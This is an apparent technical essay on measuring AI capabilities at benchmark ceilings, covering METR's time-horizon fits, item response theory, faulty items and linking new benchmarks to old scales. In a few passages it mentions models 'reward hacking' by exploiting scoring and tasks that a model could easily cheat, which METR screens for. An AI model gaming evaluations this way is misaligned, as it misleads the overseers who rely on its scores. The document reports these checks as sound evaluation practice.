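METR found that the standard curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts that a model with a horizon of several hours will almost never fail a task that takes a person one minute, but real models occasionally do. A failure that the curve gives a 0.1% chance lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure with a 50% chance. Maximizing the likelihood therefore flattens the whole curve. The flatter curve predicts more failures on one-hour tasks and fewer on 30-hour tasks, where there are no results to check it against.

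METR tested this by changing every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon, the length of task that the model completes four times out of five, almost doubled to more than two hours. A measure of ability shouldn't fall when the model does better, so the drop in the 50% horizon is a defect in the fit. It matters mainly at the ceiling, because Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon dropped substantially.

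The alternative methods included curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, fits that minimise squared errors, and rolling averages with no assumed curve. For recent models, reasonable choices of method lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most results stayed within the published intervals, but this is a weak test because the intervals are so wide.

The best-supported alternative is to give every model the same slope. This gave the best predictions when METR predicted each model's results on families of tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian later repeated the comparison on 26 models and found that a shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. A model near the ceiling has too few failures on long tasks to determine its own slope, so using a shared one replaces a noisy estimate with an assumption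 that seems roughly right. For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes with a shared slope.

The choice of tasks mattered even more. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR used only the private tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizons of most other recent models changed by 5% to 10%. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of public machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR considered the high scores legitimate, but the headline estimate still depends heavily on those few tasks.

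METR's intervals also leave out errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. In data this noisy, the tasks with the longest recorded times probably rank longest partly because their times are too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

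To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The adjusted horizon for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes with its own slope and 7 hours 51 minutes with the shared one. Before the adjustment, the two methods had differed by more than three hours. The agreement is encouraging, but the adjustment is itself an extrapolation. In METR's simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

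There is also an argument for adjusting the horizons upward, because METR's human times leave out people who gave up or got the task wrong, so the tasks may be harder than those times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

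A further assumption is that repeated attempts at a task are independent. METR usually runs each model on each task six to eight times. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all passes or all failures, but in the data 83% are. Passing one 20-hour task eight times is therefore much weaker evidence than passing eight different 20-hour tasks. METR's bootstrap partly allows for this by resampling tasks as well as attempts. An evaluator who counts all eight attempts as separate items will get an interval that is too narrow.

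These checks suggest that 12 hours is a high estimate for Opus 4.6 among METR's own fits, several of which give 7 to 9 hours. The adjustments overlap, so an evaluator can't simply apply one after another.

### Flawed items and an upper limit on the curve

An item with a wrong answer key or a broken scoring script can make a very able model fail. So can an occasional careless slip. The usual curve has no place for either, because it approaches 100% as ability grows. The standard remedy is to give the curve a lower maximum, m:

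p = m σ(α(C − D))

If m is 0.98, even a model of unlimited ability would fail 2% of the time. Adding a guessing rate gives what psychometricians call the four-parameter model.

On the 20-item test, an AI model that passes 19 items has an estimate of 3.7 under the plain Rasch model, whichever item it failed. With an upper limit of 0.995 on every item, the estimate stays close to 3.7 if the model failed one of the hardest items. If it failed one of the easiest, the estimate becomes infinite, because a slip or a flaw in the item now explains the failure better than a lack of ability. This is sensible, but that failure was the only result keeping the estimate finite.

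METR tried the same limit of 0.995 on its curves, prompted by research that suggests people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell slightly, from 12 hours to about 11. This change is in the opposite direction from the one in the 20-item example because METR also estimates each model's slope. Once the limit accounts for some of the easy failures, the fitted curve can be steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

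A single limit for all items is crude, since most items are sound and a few are badly wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) estimated a separate limit for each of 19,164 items from the results of 114 models. About two-thirds of the items had limits above 0.999. To find wrong answer keys, they fitted each item's curve twice, once with a limit of 1 and once with a limit of 0, and compared the likelihoods. A better fit with a limit of 0 means that more capable models were less likely to give the official answer. Of the 200 items this test flagged most strongly, 95% were judged mislabelled, mostly by a panel of AI models rather than by human experts.

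Extending a scale is difficult because a low limit has several possible causes. Land and Bikel list a wrong answer key, a question with no single best answer, and an item that is beyond the best models. Their fit also confines item difficulties to within two standard deviations of the average model, which keeps the calculation stable and had little effect on their search for wrong keys. But a sound item far above the best models would look flawed, and an evaluator who deleted it would lose the kind of item that could set an upper limit.

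The limit also has a large effect on the estimates. Lee reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, contain errors, and that leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Suppose a model scores 92% and the slope is 1. Its estimated ability is 2.4 logits above the benchmark's difficulty with no allowance for errors, 4.1 logits above with a limit of 93.5%, and 4.5 logits above with a limit of 93%. Changing the assumed error rate by half a percentage point therefore moves the estimate by 0.4 logits, so a reliable estimate requires an accurate count of faulty questions.

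The count should therefore come from people who read the items. Reading them takes work, but it also finds other kinds of faults. When METR built TH1.1, it removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong, or a model could easily cheat. Those 55 tasks were about a third of a suite that specialists had written and used for a year. If nobody can review the items, fitting the data with and without an upper limit at least shows how much the result depends on that limit.

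### Would a stricter success rate avoid the ceiling?

One objection is that an evaluator can avoid these problems by requiring a success rate above 50%. If a model completes 12-hour tasks half the time, its 80% or 95% horizon will be much shorter, in a range where METR has many tasks. Users also care more about reliable success than about a 50% chance of it.

If every item on a scale has the same slope, reporting the difficulty at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time, rather than 50%, does not help when the model is at the ceiling. In the Rasch model, the 80% difficulty is the AI model's ability minus 1.4 logits, so if the ability estimate is infinite, the 80% difficulty is too. Likewise, when time horizons are estimated with a shared slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and has the same relative uncertainty.

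METR's published 80% horizons differ from this because each model has its own slope. In METR's formula, the horizon for a success rate q is

h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β the slope. For Opus 4.6, a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6 give an 80% horizon of 1 hour 11 minutes and a 95% horizon of 5 minutes. When METR removed the failures on easy tasks, the results were close to a 50% horizon of 9 hours with a slope of 1. That curve gives an 80% horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes and a 95% horizon of 28 minutes. The change lowered the 50% horizon by a quarter, nearly doubled the 80% horizon and multiplied the 95% horizon by more than five. A stricter success rate has replaced uncertainty about the longest tasks with uncertainty about the slope, and a few failures on easy tasks largely determine the slope.

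Fitting a separate slope for each model can also make the ranking of models depend on the success rate chosen. In METR's first estimates, Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (4 hours 49 minutes against 2 hours 53 minutes) but a shorter 80% horizon (27 minutes against 32). Opus 4.5 may really be less reliable on short tasks, or the five-minute difference may come from a few failures that happened to flatten its curve.

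An evaluator could avoid the formula and count successes on tasks of each length. This is a good idea for the 80% horizon, since METR has enough tasks of about an hour to make the count informative. It soon becomes impractical at 95%, where measuring the success rate to within two percentage points (one standard error) takes about 120 independent tasks of similar length. Also, if one task in 20 is broken, no model can exceed 95% overall. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon, which would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be much more sensitive to broken tasks and to the choice of method.

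The 80% horizon is still worth reporting as a measure of reliability. It can't stand in for the missing upper limit.

### A form for reporting

Four entries would give readers the information they need about a model at the ceiling: a lower bound, an interval, the number of items above the estimate, and the result under two priors or, for a scale without priors, two defensible fits. A single point with error bars leaves out most of this. The table gives these entries for a perfect record on the 20-item test and for METR's corrected results for Opus 4.6.

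| Entry | 20-item test, all passed | Claude Opus 4.6 on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 2.6 logits, at the 5% level | 5.3 hours, the lower end of the 95% interval |
| Interval | 2.6 upwards, with no upper end | 5.3 to 66 hours; the longest task takes about 30 |
| Items above the estimate | none | 5 of 228 tasks at 16 hours or more |
| Two sets of assumptions | 2.6 with a narrow prior, 3.8 with a wide one | 12 hours with its own slope, 8 hours 20 minutes with a shared slope |

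The report should give the lower bound first because it changes least with the assumptions, provided that the evaluator derives it from the results and not from a narrow prior. If the interval extends past the hardest item, the report should give that item's position beside the interval, as the table does for Opus 4.6. In that case, an arrow pointing up from the lower bound is better on a chart than a dot, because readers will draw a trend line through dots.

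The evaluator should choose the two priors or fits before seeing the new model's results and use the same two for later models. At least one prior should be wide enough to allow a jump larger than any in the past. If both give nearly the same estimate, the items still determine it and an ordinary interval is enough. If the two estimates differ by more than the gap between the new model and its predecessor, the results cannot show how large the improvement was.

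## Choosing and building harder items

Only failures on sound, harder items can restore an upper limit to the estimate of a model's ability. New items are most informative when the best current model passes them about half the time. An extension also needs harder items for that model's successors. It needs some items that older models can pass as well, because the evaluator will use models tested on both the old and new sets to place the new items on the old scale.

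### Placing the items

An evaluator rarely knows how far a model's ability lies above the difficulty of the old items, so the first new items should cover a wide range. Suppose a model with a true ability of 5 logits passes every item of the 20-item Rasch test, whose hardest items have a difficulty of 2. At that ability, the old items alone give a standard error of 1.9. Adding four items at each of the difficulties 3, 5 and 7 reduces the standard error to 0.7. The model would typically pass six of the 12 new items, which gives an estimate of 5.1 with an ordinary 95% interval of about 3.8 to 6.5.

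A rough guess at the right item difficulty is good enough to start with. An item one logit away from the model's ability still provides 79% of the information of a perfectly matched one, though an item three logits away provides only 18%. The evaluator can then add items around the level where the model begins to fail.

### How many items are enough

Each Rasch item whose difficulty matches the model's ability contributes 0.25 to the information, so n of them give a standard error of about 2/√n logits. That is 0.5 logits with 16 items and 0.2 with 100. Comparing two models takes more items, because both estimates are uncertain. To detect a one-logit gap at the 5% significance level, each model needs to take about 31 well-placed items, and a half-logit gap requires about 120.

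Putting all the items at one difficulty is efficient for measuring models at that level but not stronger ones. Sixteen such items give a standard error of 0.5 logits for a model at that level, 0.8 for a model two logits higher, and 1.9 for a model four logits higher. Evenly spread items stay useful for longer as models improve. With four items per logit, the standard error stays near 0.5 except close to the ends of the range, so 32 items spread over eight logits can measure any model in the middle four logits with about that precision.

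These numbers translate into wide intervals on METR's time horizon. With a slope of 0.6, one logit corresponds to a factor of 5.3 in task length. Sixteen tasks at a model's horizon would therefore give a 95% interval from a fifth of the estimate to five times the estimate, even if the slope were known. A hundred such tasks would narrow it to between about half and double the estimate. To estimate the horizon to within 25%, METR would need roughly 860 tasks near that length, nearly four times the total in TH1.1.

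These counts all assume that the items are independent. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families of related tasks, so METR gives large families less weight. If each family had three tasks whose results had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, 75 tasks would provide about as much information as 38 unrelated ones. An evaluator on a limited budget would do better to write new kinds of task before variants of existing ones.

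### Time Horizon 1.1

METR's first extension of its suite roughly fits the square-root rule. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The rule predicts that the additional long tasks should narrow the 95% interval by about a third. On a logarithmic scale, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 shrank by 40%.

The estimates also changed, and not only at the top of the scale. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times as long on the new one. Because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days.

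METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. All 73 came from HCAST, its own collection of software tasks. They were not in the original suite but later passed its quality checks, and METR says it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. This was a sensible way to get more long tasks quickly, but part of the apparent acceleration comes from the change of tasks. That part would have been easier to separate if METR had specified the task mix in writing beforehand.

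METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran several models on the old tasks in both systems, so readers can separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks. The table gives the 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
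| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

For o3, the new software lowered the estimate by 17% and the new tasks raised it by 55%. Comparing only the first and last columns would have hidden the drop and understated the rise. Some of these differences are noise, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria on the same tasks. An evaluator who extends a scale should change the items and the software in separate steps, or at least run a few models through every combination, as METR did.

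The human completion times are the weakest part of the extension. METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five.

### METR's November 2026 update

Ten months later, that suite was also too easy for the best models. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their 20 November update that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks, as well as open-ended tasks that no program can score.

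On tasks with checkable answers, the longer suite is again hard enough to measure the best models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the leading models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, well above the 16 hours beyond which METR had called its older measurements unreliable. But at that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year. If that pace continues, METR will need tasks of about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, by late 2027 to keep the best model near the middle of its range.

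Faisal also reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. This is hard to avoid because timing people on long tasks takes so much skilled work. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, so timing 100 such tasks would take about eight years of full-time work, not counting attempts by people who give up.

The open-ended tasks are meant to test judgment. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both reports can be true only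 if the bar is lower than what METR would use.

For someone building a scale, the graded ratings are more useful than a pass-or-fail verdict. If no model has produced a useful design, the pass-or-fail version of the task has no finite difficulty and can't separate any two models. The ratings do separate Opus 5.5 from its predecessors, though they don't measure the gap in logits or hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish. That seems right, because there are very few such tasks and humans grade them, so a change of one rating category could come from the choice of task or grader.

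Tasks with an open-ended numerical score can also add headroom. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. NanoGPT speedruns are contests to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible, so a better AI model can keep improving its time after it first succeeds. But the speedrun is still only one item, so a model that is particularly good at speeding up training will score higher on it than its general ability warrants.

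Existing benchmarks can supply some hard items, but fewer than their reputations suggest. OpenAI's 98% on the revised top tier of FrontierMath leaves almost no room for that tier to measure better models. Epoch AI has also built a benchmark from unsolved mathematical problems. A model that solves one has certainly done something hard, but a failure is much less informative because nobody knows how difficult the problem is or whether it can be solved in the form the benchmark requires.

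### Broken and impossible items

New items at the top of a scale are the most likely to be broken, and their faults are the hardest to notice. When every model fails a 40-hour task, people tend to believe the task is hard rather than suspect the answer key, as they would if every model failed an easy question.

A small share of broken items is enough to create a false ceiling. Suppose all the new items have difficulty D and a fraction b of them can't be passed. However able a model is, a Rasch fit that ignores the faults can't place it higher than

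D + ln((1 − b) / b)

With 10% of the items broken, the highest possible ability estimate is 2.2 logits above the items' difficulty. With 5% broken it is 2.9 logits, and with 2% it is 3.9. An evaluator who wants to measure models up to three logits above the new items therefore needs fewer than one item in 20 to be broken.

The most reliable way to check that an item can be solved is to have a working solution. If somebody has solved the task under the conditions given to the models, and the scoring program accepts the solution, the item is at least possible. A sound task can still be impossible within a given budget. METR therefore checks whether a model had enough tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) to finish, since a model that ran out may have been able to do the task. It also searches for "reward hacks", in which a model passes by exploiting the scoring. Programs flag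 suspicious runs and several people review them. With six runs per task, the whole process took METR at least one to two weeks per model on its older suite, and longer tasks will give reviewers more to read.

Patterns in the results can help identify suspect questions. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, asked six models of increasing ability each question 20 times. They flagged questions on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. Across three sets of models, they flagged 48% to 58% of the questions in GPQA (difficult science questions), 27% to 32% in MMLU, and 4% to 8% in MATH (competition problems).

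These are rates of flagged questions, not broken ones. The test may flag up to 5% of sound questions by chance, so false alarms alone could account for the lowest rate for MATH. The rate also depends on which models answer. For the same questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 4% with models from one family and 28% with a mixture of families. Hu and colleagues rightly treat a flag as a reason for someone to read the question.

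The method is least useful for the hardest items, where an extension needs it most. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, 62% of items showed no gain between the weakest and strongest models of one family. Such flat results give no evidence of where an item belongs on the scale. If every model fails an item, someone has to solve it or read it closely to check whether it is sound.

### Guessed difficulties

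When nobody has measured the difficulty of the new items, the upper part of the scale depends on guesses. Independent errors in those guesses do little harm if there are enough items. Averaged over 26 long tasks, independent errors as large as METR expects in its expert estimates would shift the typical task length by only about 24%. A shared error, such as consistently overestimating how long week-long projects take, does not average out.

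Measured times can have a shared error too. ErnestScribbler points out that the people who complete harder tasks may be more skilled than those who complete easier ones. An excellent engineer might finish in 20 hours what would take an ordinary professional 40, and the task would then enter the scale as a 20-hour task. This would make the strongest AI models look weaker than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data and asked METR for more. An evaluator building a new suite can prevent most of the problem by having some people attempt both easy and hard tasks.

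Guessing a model's results as well as the item difficulties is worse than guessing the difficulties alone. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* examines how well the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the analysis adds ten invented benchmarks with human completion times of 2 to 96 hours and assumes the model would score zero on all of them. The result is explicitly a rough estimate, and the assumption may be reasonable for work that takes a person days.

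Invented failures supply the upper limit on ability that the data lack. Suppose a model has passed every item of the 20-item test, and an evaluator adds four invented failures at a difficulty of 5. The estimate is then 3.8. With the same four failures at a difficulty of 8, it is 5.2, although nobody has learned anything more about the model. Invented failures are a prior on ability in another form, and an estimate based on them belongs in a report only alongside the estimate from a second, equally plausible set.

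### Items chosen because current models fail them

A quick way to build a hard test is to write many questions, run the best model on them, and keep the ones it gets wrong. This produces harder items on average, but it distorts the scale in several ways.

When items are selected because a model failed them, those failures exaggerate the items' difficulty. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of items that the model has a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of passing on any one attempt. The evaluator runs the model once and discards every item it passes. The model has scored zero on the remaining items, but its true average chance of passing them is 38%. If the evaluator runs the same model again next month, it will score about 38%, and a careless reader will mistake this for progress. The evaluator can easily avoid this error by discarding the results used for selection and running the model again before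 fitting anything.

Keeping only the items a model fails also concentrates the broken ones, since no model passes them. If 3% of the candidates are broken and the model passes half of the sound ones, about 6% of the surviving items will be broken. If the model passes 90% of the sound ones, the share rises to 24%, and at 98% it reaches 61%. The method therefore gets worse as models improve, even if the question writers are as careful as before. The evaluator has to check the surviving items, because a low fault rate among the candidates doesn't guarantee a low rate among the survivors.

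A subtler bias remains after both corrections. The filter keeps items that the model used for filtering is particularly bad at. Another model of equal ability but different weaknesses will score higher on those items and appear more able. Filtering with several models from different developers reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because later models will have weaknesses of their own. It is better to select items for a property that doesn't depend on any AI model's results, such as the human time they require, even though some will turn out to be easy. The easy items are still useful because older models can pass them.

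### Items that test a different skill

A hard item may be sound and well measured but still not belong on the scale. One example is a long item made by joining short ones together. A model with a 99% chance of solving each of 100 one-hour problems has only a 37% chance of solving them all, so the chain looks very difficult even though it mainly tests reliability. METR requires tasks to be coherent pieces of work that can't be split into independent parts, and it would count this chain as a one-hour task done 100 times.

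Real work is the most attractive source of hard items, but also the most likely to change what the scale measures. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, so the tasks leave plenty of room to measure stronger models. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on the ECI. If those grades were pass rates on Rasch items, the models would be 0.9 logits apart. With so few tasks, some of that gap may be chance. If it is real, adding many such tasks to the ECI would separate two models that now score about the same, and readers could not tell from the single number that a different mix of skills was responsible.

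Faisal describes an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam that found a larger discrepancy. Naam used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate the 80% horizon on real tasks, and got about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. With a slope of 0.6, a factor of that size is a little over two logits.

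Some of this gap probably comes from how people measure human time. METR's times are for someone with little prior knowledge of the project, such as a new contractor, whereas employees already know their own code and work faster. A task that takes an employee 15 minutes might take a new contractor two hours. Real tasks also tend to be messier and harder to score, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messy tasks. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't add real tasks to METR's suite based on their human times alone, because every model would then appear much less capable than before.

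A trial run can detect such a mismatch before the new items become part of the scale. The evaluator gives the new items to several models whose abilities were already measured with the old ones, then compares the gaps between the models on the two sets. For time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian recommend also plotting each task's estimated difficulty for AI models against its human time, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. New tasks that all lie far to one side of the line through the old ones are probably measuring something else. METR's judgment tasks may well be like this, and if so they need their own scale.

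## Linking a new benchmark through the few models that have taken both

A new set of hard items has no position on the old scale at first. Results on the new set can show that one item is two logits harder than another, but not how far either lies above the old items. An evaluator has to work out that distance from link models, the AI models with results on both sets. The ECI and most other scales depend on this step, but METR's time horizon avoids it because METR places each task by how long it takes people.

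### Why only recent models link

Nobody ran most older models on the new items, and running them now would often produce only zeros. The newest models, by contrast, pass nearly all the old items. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable, and that the later reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both score close to the maximum on WinoGrande.

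The 20-item test shows how narrow the useful range of abilities is. Its hardest items have a difficulty of 2, and the extension described earlier adds 12 items, four at each of the difficulties 3, 5 and 7. A model with an ability of 0 has an 80% chance of failing all 12 new items, and a model with an ability of 5 has a 74% chance of passing all 20 old ones. The table gives the standard error of each model's ability estimate on each set, and of the difference between the two estimates, which the link uses.

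| Model's ability | Error on the old items | Error on the new items | Error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.74 | 2.0 |

Standard errors are unreliable for near-perfect and near-zero records, so those for models at 0 and 5 are rough, but the pattern is clear. An evaluator would need about three or four models at 0 or at 5 to learn as much about the link as from one model at 3. If the best models advance quickly along the scale, there may be only one generation of models near 3.

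### Three ways to place the new items

In separate calibration, the evaluator fits the new benchmark by itself. This gives its items and the link models positions on a scale with its own arbitrary zero. Under the Rasch model, the shift from the new scale to the old one is the mean difference between the link models' two abilities:

B = mean(C_old − C_new)

Adding B to every position on the new scale moves it onto the old scale. If the two scales may also have different units, the evaluator needs a stretch, A, as well. A common choice is the ratio of the standard deviations of the link models' abilities:

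A = SD(C_old) / SD(C_new)

B = mean(C_old) − A × mean(C_new)

A position x on the new scale then becomes Ax + B on the old one.

Suppose three link models passed 18, 19 and 20 of the 20 old items, and their abilities on the new benchmark are −1.0, 0.2 and 0.5. Maximum likelihood gives the model with the perfect record an infinite ability on the old scale, so the shift is infinite too. This will happen often at the ceiling. If three link models all have an ability of 4, the chance that at least one passes all 20 old items is 83%. The evaluator therefore has to use an estimator that gives finite values, and the choice of estimator affects the position of every new item. The table keeps the three new abilities the same and changes only the old ones.

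| Estimator for the old test | Old abilities | Shift alone | Stretch, if fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2.9, 3.7, infinite | infinite | none |
| Warm's method | 2.7, 3.4, 4.6 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
| Prior with s = 2 | 2.5, 3.1, 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.82 |
| Prior with s = 1 | 1.9, 2.2, 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.44 |

With the shift alone, a new item at 2.0 on its own scale is at 5.7, 5.2 or 4.3 on the old one. The stretches differ even more. Warm's method makes the new scale 21% longer and the narrow prior makes it less than half as long, even though every row uses the same results from both tests.

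Another approach is to fit the old and new results together while holding the old items' difficulties and slopes at their published values. This puts the new items on the old scale without a separate shift or stretch. Any errors in the old values remain uncorrected and affect the estimates for the new items.

The evaluator can also estimate all abilities, difficulties and slopes in one joint fit, without fixing any at their earlier values. This uses every result, including those from models that took only part of either set. The new results can also correct the old difficulty estimates, which is useful when few models had passed the hardest old items.

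The methods treat past scores differently:

| Method | Old item difficulties | Models with only old results | Link models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calibration, then shift and stretch | unchanged | unchanged | can keep their published scores |
| Old item values held fixed | unchanged | unchanged | change, because new results now count |
| Joint fit | may change | may change | may change |

Anyone who has to defend published scores will prefer to hold the old values fixed. For research, a joint fit is usually better, as long as readers know that past scores can change. Separate calibration makes the link easy to inspect, because a model whose difference between the two scales is far from the others' stands out. A joint fit absorbs the same disagreement into its estimates, so readers don't see it.

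If every link model passed every old item, the data can't set an upper limit on the new benchmark's position on the old scale, whichever method is used. Moving those models and the new items up the scale by the same amount leaves the predictions for the new benchmark unchanged and makes the perfect old records slightly more probable, so the likelihood keeps rising. The ability estimate for a single model with a perfect record has no upper limit for the same reason.

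### How large the linking error is

Each link model has one difference between its ability estimates on the two tests, and the linking error is the standard error of the mean difference. Suppose the three link models have abilities of about 4 on the 20-item test, where the standard error is 1.2, and the new benchmark measures them with a standard error of 0.5. Each difference then has a standard error of √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3, and their mean has a standard error of 1.3/√3 ≈ 0.75 logits. A 95% interval for the new benchmark's position extends about 1.5 logits in each direction.

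Ten link models in the middle of the old scale give a much smaller linking error than three at the ceiling. With standard errors of 0.54 on the old items and 0.5 on the new ones, each model's difference has an error of 0.74, and the mean of ten has an error of about 0.23. Matching these ten would take about 31 models at the ceiling, because each ceiling model is measured less precisely. Adding more new items hardly helps the three ceiling models. Even if the new benchmark measured them perfectly, the linking error would still be 0.69.

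A hard benchmark can't measure mid-scale models to within 0.5 logits because they fail nearly every item on it. The new benchmark can reach that precision only if it includes some items those models can pass.

The linking error shifts the new benchmark and every model measured only on it by the same amount, so it cancels when an evaluator compares two such models. It remains in any comparison between a new model and an old one, and therefore matters most to people who use the scale to measure progress over time.

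Both figures, 0.75 and 0.23, assume that the link models' errors are independent, which is too optimistic. All the link models take the same items, so if the old scale overstates the difficulty of its few hardest items, the ability estimate of every link model near the ceiling will be too high, because it depends largely on those items. The link models also tend to come from the same few developers, which train them on similar data for similar uses. If all of them were trained heavily on the kind of problem in the new benchmark, the evaluator will underestimate the difficulty of the new items, and therefore also the ability of any later model without that training.

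If σ is the standard error of one difference, n is the number of link models and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the linking error becomes

σ √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

A correlation of 0.3 raises the error from 0.75 to 0.95 for the three ceiling models and from 0.23 to 0.45 for the ten mid-scale ones. At that correlation, adding more similar models could not reduce the mid-scale error below 0.40. An evaluator gains more from one link model with a different developer and training method than from several more versions of the same model.

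The ECI's data contain weak evidence that developers train towards particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks on which leading developers publish results with those on which they don't. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year. The difference was not statistically significant, but a systematic error of that size would be easy to miss.

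Comparing people with AI models gives a more extreme example. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. Linking the two benchmarks through people would make GPQA appear far harder, while linking them through those models would make ARC-AGI appear harder. A link always describes how two benchmarks relate for the kind of test-taker that took both.

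### Errors in the stretch

An error in the stretch has no effect at the link models' average ability, but its effect grows with distance from that point. If the stretch is 20% too large, a model four logits above that average comes out 0.8 logits too high. Combining this with an independent linking error of 0.75 logits in the shift gives a total uncertainty of about 1.1 logits. The new benchmark was meant to measure the models furthest above the link models, where the stretch matters most and the evaluator has the least evidence about it.

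An error of 20% is not unusually large. The standard error of the stretch is roughly σ/(s√(n − 1)), where s is the standard deviation of the link models' abilities. With ten mid-scale models and a standard deviation of one logit, the standard error is about 25%, and doubling the standard deviation halves it. With three ceiling models and a standard deviation of half a logit, the standard error is larger than the stretch itself.

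With so few link models, assuming a stretch of 1 is usually better than estimating it. This replaces a large random error with a possible systematic one. The assumption is reasonable when the old and new items are similar in form and scoring, but not for the ECI, where the slopes of whole benchmarks can differ by a factor of more than two.

For whole benchmarks, the gap between the link models' ECIs determines the slope of the new benchmark, given their scores on it. Suppose two link models have ECIs of 160 and 164 and score 20% and 35% on a new benchmark. Their scores are 0.77 logits apart, so the slope is 0.77/4 ≈ 0.19 and the difficulty is about 167. A later model that scores 80% gets an ECI of 174.5. If the weaker link model were still at 160 but the gap were really three points, the later model's ECI would be 170.8, and if the gap were five points, it would be 178.1. An error of one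 point in the gap therefore changes the later model's ECI by about 3.6 points.

This example gives a range of seven points even though the three benchmark scores have no noise. Using only link models that score 20% and 35% adds to the uncertainty, because the later model's score is well above both. If the stronger link model scored 65% instead, the evaluator would have to extrapolate much less.

### Errors along a chain

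Most long-running scales depend on more than one link. When the newest models saturate the second benchmark too, the evaluator links a third to the second, and later a fourth to the third. If the linking errors are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. Over three links, an error of 0.75 logits per link becomes an error of 1.3 logits between the first and fourth benchmarks, and an error of 0.23 per link becomes 0.40.

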